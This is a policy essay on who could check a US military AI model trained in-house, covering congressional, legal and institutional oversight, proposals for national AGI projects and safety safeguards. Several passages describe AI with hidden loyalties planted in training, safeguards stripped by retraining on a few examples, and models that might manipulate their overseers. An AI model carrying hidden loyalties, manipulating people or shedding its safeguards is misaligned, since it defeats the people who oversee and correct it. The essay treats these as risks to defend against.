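Congress has the most power to check a military AI project because it can refuse to fund it. The research around a frontier training run costs billions of dollars, which is hard to hide in a small budget line. But most members might not learn what the money was for. If the Pentagon ran the project as a special access programme, its most restricted category of secret work, the defence secretary would normally have to notify the defence committees 30 days before it started. For the most sensitive programmes,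 the secretary can tell only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. Those members could not take the details to outside experts, and secrecy could stop them from warning the public, as it stopped Senator Wyden from revealing the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

Congressional committees can also demand documents and testimony, but the White House is trying to control the responses. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered all federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. The same week, Trump's counsel told federal agencies to get White House approval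 before agreeing to appear before Congress. The order would cover a laboratory run by a contractor, and the instruction to agencies would cover one staffed by civil servants.

The White House says that some congressional leaders have been harassing contractors to get privileged material. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, replies that contractors must now choose between an immediate threat to their survival and later contempt proceedings. Congress might win in court, but slowly. Trump's first White House counsel, Don McGahn, testified more than two years after a House committee subpoenaed him in 2019, and a military could replace its model several times in that period.

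The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has staff cleared to read secret documents, and it worked out why the Thor missile failed more often than the Jupiter. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which could include much of what a military would do with a frontier model. A judge dismissed GAO's first lawsuit for records, filed in 2002 over Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

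GAO may also soon be less independent. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, to lead it for a 15-year term. Congress normally helps choose candidates through a bipartisan process, but a Senate committee aide said the White House had bypassed that process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). The committee approved Ueland anyway, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then kept the nomination out of a single vote on many nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation vote*). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warns that GAO's independence would be at risk for the full term (*Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head*, 2026).

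### Insiders who report problems

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but also reports to Congress. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans, intelligence or other serious security matters, and the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The office still criticised Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that December for sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. Hegseth had declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general could not force him to answer questions.

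An inspector general would probably need a tip from someone on the project. Federal law protects service members, most civilian staff and most contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, though staff at intelligence agencies have separate and generally weaker protections. The law protects nobody who gives secrets to a reporter. Even people who use the permitted channels need to reach someone with influence. Bob Peurifoy, for example, had warned about the SRAM-A missile for years before Senator Glenn happened to visit Sandia.

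### Courts

A court can give the Pentagon binding orders, but only after someone with a legal stake sues. Anthropic sued because it had contracts and a reputation to defend. Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov, including that the company could not alter it after delivery, comes from that lawsuit.

People harmed by an in-house model would have no supplier to sue. Civilians might never find out that the model was involved, and service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The White House also wrote NSPM-11 so that nobody can enforce it in court.

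The government can also ask a judge to keep secret evidence out of a case. The leading precedent, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began with the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal although no judge had read the report. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment. A laboratory could make the same claim about a report on why its model failed.

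### The testing centre, journalists and allies

The Commerce Department has its own centre for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It depends on voluntary cooperation and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and Congress began asking why in August.

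Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings. If the military built a model in-house, the president would command the developer while the White House informally supervised the tester. The White House has been secretive about commercial models too. By September it had not published the testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

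Journalists can sue for unclassified records, as Biddle did to obtain the AI companies' contracts, but otherwise depend on people willing to talk. Checking is also easier when outsiders know who is in charge. After the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, its website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, though earlier versions had listed other officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would not confirm who ran Maven. An anonymous source said that the colonel appointed to run it in August had already left the post.

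Savan Kong, the Pentagon's former chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganising is normal, but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The Pentagon declined to give the missing names when asked. A rebuild of the website could explain why they are missing from it, but not why the Pentagon declined to provide them.

Allied governments would see even less, because the United States would probably keep the model's weights from foreigners. They could still refuse to connect their networks to the model or to supply intelligence for its use. That would make the programme harder to run, but it probably wouldn't stop one that the US government values. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought the American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state disputed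 the report, and the strikes continued.

### Laws written for companies

The main AI laws would add little to these checks. The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exclusion applies to both public and private organisations. A purely military system would therefore be exempt whether France's armed forces used one from Mistral or built their own.

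The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if the armed forces lent their system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, but California and New York have similar state laws. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth as many as in the example run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB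 53 September 2025* (2025), and within 72 hours in New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

Neither law would do much about a laboratory staffed by government employees. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, defined as an individual or nongovernmental organisation. California's law leaves "person" undefined, but both states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and a military laboratory would have no sales to count toward the $500 million. The Constitution also generally prevents states from regulating federal operations without Congress's permission.

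It is less clear whether the two state laws would apply to a contractor-run laboratory. The contractor would be a "person" under both laws, and a large one would pass the revenue test. However, California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and both states let developers redact what they publish to protect national security. The Supreme Court also held in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned plant doing federal work, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly consents. No court has applied that rule to an AI law, but it would probably protect training at a government site better than training in the contractor's own data centre.

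These exemptions matter less while militaries buy their models. A company that supplies the Pentagon usually sells a similar model to civilians, and because the state and European laws apply to the civilian model, the public learns something about a system close to the military one. An in-house model might have no civilian counterpart. Staff could also lose a protection. California bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally.

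A bill that senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in October 2026 is also written for a military that buys its models. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report worrying behaviour, and would have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

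All these reports would go to the Pentagon, which makes sense when a company knows more about the model than its customer does. If government employees trained the model, the Pentagon would already have the information, and Congress would need a different law to get it.

### What classification protects and what it costs

The best reason to classify a military model is that nobody could disable a stolen copy. Detailed test results can also help an enemy, because anyone with a list of inputs that confuse a targeting model knows what to try against it.

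But classification also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 40% with ten reviewers and over 99% with 100. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the chance would be lower for ten people from one laboratory, and a few outsiders with different methods could help more than a larger internal team. IBM and the NSA designed DES to resist one kind of attack years before the public knew of it, but they missed another that an outsider found.

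One compromise is to let federally funded research centres check secret tests, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for commercial models. It names four candidates, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres are independent of AI companies, but the Pentagon sponsors all four and would be the developer of an in-house model. They could still catch technical errors, but would find it hard to tell their sponsor to abandon its own model.

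Classification can hide the rules for military AI as well as the models. President Biden's framework for AI in national security banned some uses and required extra scrutiny for others. NSPM-11 replaced it in June 2026 and, as EPIC points out, has no public equivalent of those rules. The memorandum called for a classified annex by 3 September, which might contain strict limits or exceptions to the public text, and outsiders cannot tell which. The public text makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, although their own use of AI most needs checking.

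Officials could keep the weights secret and still publish much else, such as the model's behaviour rules, the kinds of test it had passed and the number of serious failures. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide errors or lawbreaking. But officials usually judge their own compliance, and the accident report in *Reynolds* suggests that they can judge themselves leniently.

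### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The dispute over Anthropic divided people partly because they disagree about whether a company is a legitimate check on the armed forces. Anthropic's defenders argue that a supplier can refuse a dangerous request, that its staff can protest, and that the public can read in its system cards what a model can do. Training models in-house would remove all of these checks.

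Staff protest has the longest record. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which at first used AI to find objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But Palantir soon took over Google's role, and Microsoft and Amazon also joined the project. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon therefore lost one supplier for several years because of the protest, but the project continued.

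It did start a public argument, which Toh and Mullins credit with making people face the dangers of automating warfare and, to a lesser extent, the question of whether the military should outsource such work. The public hears much less about protest inside a secret government project. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms. They sent it through official channels, but Truman never saw it before the bombing, and it stayed secret for years.

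On the other side, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has objected to putting military policy "in the hands of one private company". Voters can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a company's veto may not always protect civilians. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. No elected official made that decision, and Musk's company SpaceX now supplies AI to the Pentagon.

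Like Michael, Toh and Mullins want technology companies to have less power. Michael wants suppliers to stop limiting what the military may lawfully do, while Toh and Mullins worry that a military that rents its AI cannot properly supervise the models and data behind life-and-death decisions. They argue that the government should rebuild its own expertise to restore democratic control, even if that causes some inefficiency.

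Their argument is persuasive about expertise, since nobody can supervise a system they do not understand. But public ownership brings democratic control only if the public's representatives can see what the owner is doing. The government owned Hanford, yet it hid the 1949 iodine release from people downwind for 37 years.

A company's veto is a weaker check than a law. Anthropic chose its own limits and could have dropped them, and within months the Pentagon had made agreements with other AI companies. The veto was valuable mainly because it made the dispute public. If government engineers had objected to the same uses of a secret in-house model, their managers could have overruled or reassigned them without anyone outside knowing. Losing system cards would matter less, because companies publish much more about their commercial models than about the military versions.

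### Orders that a soldier would refuse

An obedient in-house model might also weaken a check inside the armed forces. American soldiers have a duty to disobey orders that are plainly criminal, and a leader who wants to use the army illegally has to worry that some of them will. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove that worry. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

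1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or illegally holds on to it, has needed help from many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. Those people can refuse, warn others or work slowly, which makes such attempts riskier.
3. AI systems could eventually do much of their work, from watching opponents to flying armed drones.
4. If the systems obey whoever is in charge, a small group could do what once required thousands of willing people.

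Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty planted during training, and powerful AI that only a few people can use. An in-house programme could make open loyalty and restricted access more likely, because the same chain of command would write the model's rules, train it and hold the only copies. But the head of an AI company could also use its models to seize power, a danger Davidson and colleagues take just as seriously. In-house training would take control of military AI away from company leaders and concentrate it in the government.

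Surveillance is the clearest example of how AI could replace people. By the end of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month. At 200 tokens each, that is 30 million tokens, which a commercial model could read for well under $1,000. A government that used a model would not need those analysts, who might object or talk to a senator.

Yet the analysts on SHAMROCK treated the work as routine for 30 years, and sceptics can fairly reply that people refuse illegal orders too rarely to support this argument. Even when someone refuses, it may not help. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so his superiors replaced him and the troops went in. But even rare refusals can matter. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt in August 1991 failed partly because officers of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building.

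Today's models can search records, write software and break into computers, but they cannot occupy a parliament building, because an army still needs people to drive most of its vehicles and guard its prisoners. Secret surveillance and hacking are therefore a greater danger in the next few years than a robot army.

Another objection is that a model able to refuse orders could fail when the country needs it, a prospect that troubled Judge Katsas in the Anthropic case. An enemy might feed it false reports that make a lawful order look like a war crime. The model might also lack information the commander has, such as that enemy troops are firing from a building marked as a school. A narrow rule would reduce this risk by having the model decline only flagrantly illegal orders, which soldiers must also refuse. It would stop and alert a military lawyer, without sabotaging anything. Even a short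 pause could be fatal in missile defence, so such a rule would suit planning and intelligence work better than systems that must react in seconds.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with coups, and the military could train its own model to follow them. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and limits on how many military systems one person can command. They advise against putting the best AI into a single central project unless other dangers make it necessary.

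However, anyone who can retrain the model can also remove the rule. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples, which is much faster than changing what an army's soldiers are willing to do. The rule would therefore protect the public only if someone outside the chain of command controlled changes to the weights or regularly tested the copy in use. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective", which is compatible with a model that refuses unlawful orders. But the public text doesn't assign anyone outside the executive branch to check that the model would refuse them.

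## What the historical cases suggest for organising a government programme

Frontier AI differs from the nuclear, code-making and missile programmes, which also differed from one another. Politicians who want the US government to build advanced AI still usually cite the Manhattan Project.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Missiles and spacecraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading knowledge at the start | University physicists | The NSA and GCHQ | Army arsenals and aircraft companies | A few companies |
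| Commercial market | None for bombs | Small until the 1970s, then large | Little at first, satellite launches later | Very large |
| Pace | Fast until about 1960, then slow | A standard cipher lasted about 20 years | Several years per design | New models every few months |
| Who built | Contractors at government laboratories | Government mathematicians, on commercial computers | Mostly contractors | Companies |
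| Who checked | The services and laboratories, later a safety board | The agencies, later outside researchers | The services and NASA | Companies, invited outsiders and some government testers |
| What forced safety improvements | Crashes, persistent insiders and Congress | Published attacks, leaks and lawsuits | Fatal accidents | So far, mostly company choices, public incidents and a few laws |

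### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is most useful for questions of organisation. In all three older fields, people who were responsible for a deadline also judged whether the product was safe, and they often judged it leniently. Managers of an AI programme could do the same. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* finds the closest match with the 1940s in frontier AI's need for enormous sites, power supplies and protection from spies.

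The comparison is much weaker on money and talent. In 1942 the government could recruit most of the leading physicists because no company wanted to pay them to build a bomb. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US economic output, or about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The magazine reports that about the same yearly investment was committed to Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI. A government programme on that scale would therefore only have matched one private project.

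The Manhattan Project also depended on decades of open research and on help from allies, especially Britain, as The National Interest (2025) points out. A secret laboratory could use science that was already published, but would have to produce later advances itself. Rivals could use the published work too. CSIS notes that the AI race relies on known mathematics and model designs, so secrecy would protect a government's weights and refinements but not the basic method.

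As Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* points out, a bomb was also a clearer goal than AI, whose end goals are vague. The physicists at Los Alamos knew after one test that they had succeeded. But a team building a general-purpose model can always improve it, so its managers need to decide in advance what would be good enough and what would make them stop.

An in-house model would in one respect resemble a nuclear weapon more than a commercial model does, because the military would not release it to the public. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She writes that the harm from a company's model comes after release, when people misuse it. Keeping a model in-house would remove that route to harm, but a few officials would then control the model instead of a few executives.

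Famous programmes are also a biased sample. People remember the atomic bomb and the Moon landing because they worked. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four launches. Governments have backed ambitious AI programmes before. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992, and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion in the decade from 1983. Both produced useful research but fell far short of the machine intelligence their planners had promised. The safety record is biased the other way, because disasters prompt long investigations, while historians have little to read about programmes that quietly avoided them. The cases are therefore good evidence of how a programme can go wrong, but they can't tell us reliably how often that happens.

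### Plans for a government project

Most published plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. A military might want a less capable system, but it would still have to decide who owns the weights and who does the safety work.

#### Merging the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the joint venture would presumably hold the model weights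 while the government controlled their use.

The companies' researchers would presumably still do the safety work, but officials would decide whether to delay a training run when the evidence was unclear. Aschenbrenner thinks competing companies would find it hard to slow down together, whereas a single project could give up part of its lead to solve a safety problem. But he is not confident a government project would be competent at this.

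He trusts the existing checks on government power, including generals who refuse illegal orders, because they already restrain leaders who have nuclear weapons. But if AI replaced the people who can refuse such orders, as Davidson and colleagues fear, the project could weaken the checks it relied on.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a similar idea first among its 32 recommendations. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and their supplies would get a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of other customers' orders.

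Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the plan, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He said the Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry. It did, but the government owned the laboratories, the plants and the bombs. The commission did not settle who would own the weights, and it named no safety body in its recommendation. When asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the United States had it than China. The plan's main weakness is that it sets speed as the goal and makes nobody responsible for deciding when to stop.

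#### Deterring a single project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the commission's plan. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety centre, Eric Schmidt used to lead Google, and Alexandr Wang then led Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier. They argue that if the United States tried to build AI that could dominate China or escape control, China would spy on the project, then secretly sabotage the training, then openly hack the site's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could postpone superintelligence.

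Under their strategy, companies would keep the weights, guard them more closely and do much of the safety work, while governments tracked AI chips and watched rival projects. But deterrence requires both sides to know what would provoke an attack, and training runs have no obvious red line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

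#### Sharing or limiting control

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse than several, because it would concentrate so much power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and it would be closer to the government than any of several companies could be.

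Forethought also suggests a way to limit the damage. The central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would post-train them and sell access. The project would own the original weights and share the safety work with the companies. But a project whose power made such limits necessary might be able to ignore them, and Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

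*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) examines the option of several governments building AGI together. A treaty would then govern ownership and safety work. Partner governments could monitor one another, which a purely American project would not allow, but they would have to agree on military uses before anyone could rely on the model. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a national project. Forethought published the series as unfinished work it did not plan to continue.

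#### Control without ownership

"Soft nationalisation" is a forecast that the US government will gradually take more control of AI companies without buying them. It could vet their staff, set security rules, restrict their customers, ration computing power or take shares. The companies would keep the model weights and do most of the safety work, under growing supervision.

The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than they fit a merger. The White House set up NSA testing and tightened contract terms, but no government took over a frontier laboratory. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that, with this restriction, the company accepted the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

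Under soft nationalisation, though, responsibility can be unclear, since officials and executives can blame each other when something goes wrong. A company also keeps some power to refuse. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Katrina Mulligan answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI, and said the company controls which models it deploys. In a crisis, a government might find that unacceptable and take full ownership.

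The argument over ownership has since become more openly political. In October, Ackerman wrote in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control a technology he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) replied to such demands in general, saying that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. Neither position settles who would check a military-owned model.

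### Would one project slow the race or start one?

People who want a single American project often say that it would make the race safer, because if the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause to fix a problem without China overtaking it. Forethought accepts that logic but doubts that a single project would increase the lead. To illustrate why, the invented figures below give the months until each country reaches some dangerous level of capability.

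| | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| One project, and China does not react | 18 | 33 | 15 |
| One project, and China speeds up | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| One project, and China steals the weights | 18 | 19 | 1 |

In the second row, pooling the companies' chips gives the United States six more months to spend on safety. In the third, both countries arrive sooner and the United States has less time to spare than it started with. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how China would respond and how well the project could protect its model weights.

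Harris and Harris (2025), who run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to hide. Harris and Harris think China would respond by accelerating its own projects, and might delay exports of electrical transformers and other parts that American data centres need. They still favour preparing for a project because they believe China is already racing and stealing from American companies. They also say sabotage is just as likely if development stays private.

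Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same visibility. They say burying a large data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and hackers could still get in.

A single project would at least reduce competition between American companies. But Forethought points out that competition can also improve safety, when companies look for faults in one another's models or publish research to appear more responsible. Teams inside one project could still race each other. Officials who had won funding by promising to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause the project.

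The Manhattan Project supports that last worry. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near one, yet the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. Secrecy also did not preserve the American lead for long. The Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. This is only one case, though it is the one supporters of an AI project cite most, and the war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project another reason to continue.

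If a military laboratory trained its own model, the companies would probably carry on competing, so the United States would gain none of the benefits of merging them, while China might still see the laboratory as a bid for dominance. China's reaction would depend partly on the laboratory's size. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier example would use about 160 megawatts, far less than the biggest commercial sites, and a model well behind the frontier would give China little reason to attack. But satellites can show how much power a building uses, not what its owners are training there. If the Pentagon wanted only a modest model, saying so publicly and keeping the site small would help reassure China.

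### Five devices for an in-house model

Suppose the Pentagon went ahead with the example run of 10²⁷ operations, at a cost of $1–2 billion. It could borrow five practices from the older programmes and apply them in roughly the order below. The rough cost estimates assume that each specialist costs $1 million a year.

#### A contractor-run laboratory with independent staff

The Pentagon would first choose who employs the researchers. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, a university or non-profit could pay them more than the civil service can. Five hundred specialists would cost $500 million a year, about five times what they would cost at the top civil-service rate. That is much less than the $5–20 billion of research computing that might accompany the training run.

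Employing staff through a contractor does not by itself make them independent. The contract would have to forbid the Pentagon from removing people for reporting a danger, and it should not tie the contractor's fee to delivery dates. It should run long enough that the contractor does not have to worry about renewal every time it reports bad news. Even then, the arrangement could fail as it did in the nuclear weapons complex, where Sandia's staff treated delivery dates as absolute and Rockwell broke environmental laws under the Energy Department's supervision.

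#### Borrowed safety researchers

The laboratory would next need people who had done alignment training before. Twenty researchers on loan from AI companies would cost about $20 million a year. The Pentagon already has an exchange scheme in which companies lend staff and keep paying them, so the companies could cover some of that cost. The researchers could teach a new team which training mistakes to avoid, but they could not bring their employers' private grading models or test questions.

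A company has little reason to lend scarce experts to a project that might replace its product, unless it hopes for a contract in return. The visiting experts would also learn secrets that could later help their employers, so the Pentagon would have to limit what they saw, which would make them less useful. Some experts would refuse to take part. In early 2026, according to Slashdot, about 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their companies not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The Pentagon has also excluded Anthropic, which publishes more about its safety failures than most developers.

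#### An authority that can stop the run

Before training began, the Pentagon would set up a technical authority with the power to halt it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes rules that such an office could adapt. She takes no position on whether the government should run a project. Her rules would work roughly like this:

1. Technical staff report on the model at regular intervals, whenever it shows a capability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. OpenAI's framework used a factor of two and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, the first rule would trigger six reports and the second only two.
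2. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can have the run stopped at once. One designated person carries out the order and has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
3. Whoever asked for the halt explains it within about an hour. More senior people must approve a longer pause, and a civilian board of technical experts has the final say.
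4. The board also votes before pre-training, after pre-training, before anyone uses the model internally and before the model gets access to new systems. The developers must present evidence that the next step is safe, and a simple majority is not enough.

Congress would need to grant the board its powers, so that the project's managers could not take them away. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also take it to an independent panel, and someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, has a similar process.

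Briefly stopping a training run is cheap. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $150,000 to $300,000 an hour. A month would cost about $110 million to $220 million, or around a tenth of the price of the run, though the laboratory could give the chips other work in the meantime. The bigger problem, and the one a commander would complain about, is falling further behind the companies.

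Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse the right to stop a run, which is why long pauses need senior approval. Deciding what evidence is good enough to continue a run is harder. An authority has to stop some runs to be useful, but it would not last long if it stopped them all. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can yet prove that much more advanced models are safe, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

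Nuclear engineers had numerical limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military AI should meet established risk thresholds like any other safety-critical system, and warns of a race to the bottom if it does not. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, though that figure comes from an interview years later and physicists who worked on the calculation disputed it. Even so, the physicists could work out whether the air would burn. There is no equivalent calculation yet for the chance that a model will deceive its users, so the authority could set a limit without having a reliable way to tell whether a model met it.

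#### A second laboratory

Once the first laboratory had a model, a second could try to show that the model was unsafe. Making the second laboratory a full competitor would roughly double the cost. If the two shared 100,000 chips, each training run would take about 580 days, and the model would be out of date before the run finished.

A cheaper version would give the second laboratory a copy of the weights and 5% of the research computing, worth $250 million to $1 billion. Its staff would look for hidden behaviour and bad test results, and the first laboratory would have to respond to their findings before the board voted. This resembles the Drell panel's plan for Los Alamos and Livermore to lead reviews of each other's designs.

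The two laboratories might share the same blind spots, particularly if they hired from the same companies. They might also compete to please the Pentagon. The government founded Livermore to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, not to make it safer. A second copy of the weights also gives thieves another target.

#### Outside reviewers with clearances

Finally, people who worked for neither laboratory would examine the model before the armed forces used it and again after each major update. A permanent group of 12, twice the size of the METR team that worked inside Anthropic, would cost about $12 million a year. Funding the group would be easier than finding 12 experts and getting them security clearances, which would take many months.

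Harris and Harris say overseers should constantly talk to researchers directly, because some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. They also suggest nobody be allowed to question a very persuasive model alone. Both rules would cost almost nothing and would suit reviewers as well as staff.

The reviewers could fail even if nobody abolished them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still exists, but it has only one of its five seats filled and cannot get some of the Energy Department's records. Congress could let reviewers stay until their successors arrived, give them a legal right to the model and its training records, and require them to publish their votes even when their reasons were secret. A defence secretary could still use the model over their objections, but the public would know they had objected.
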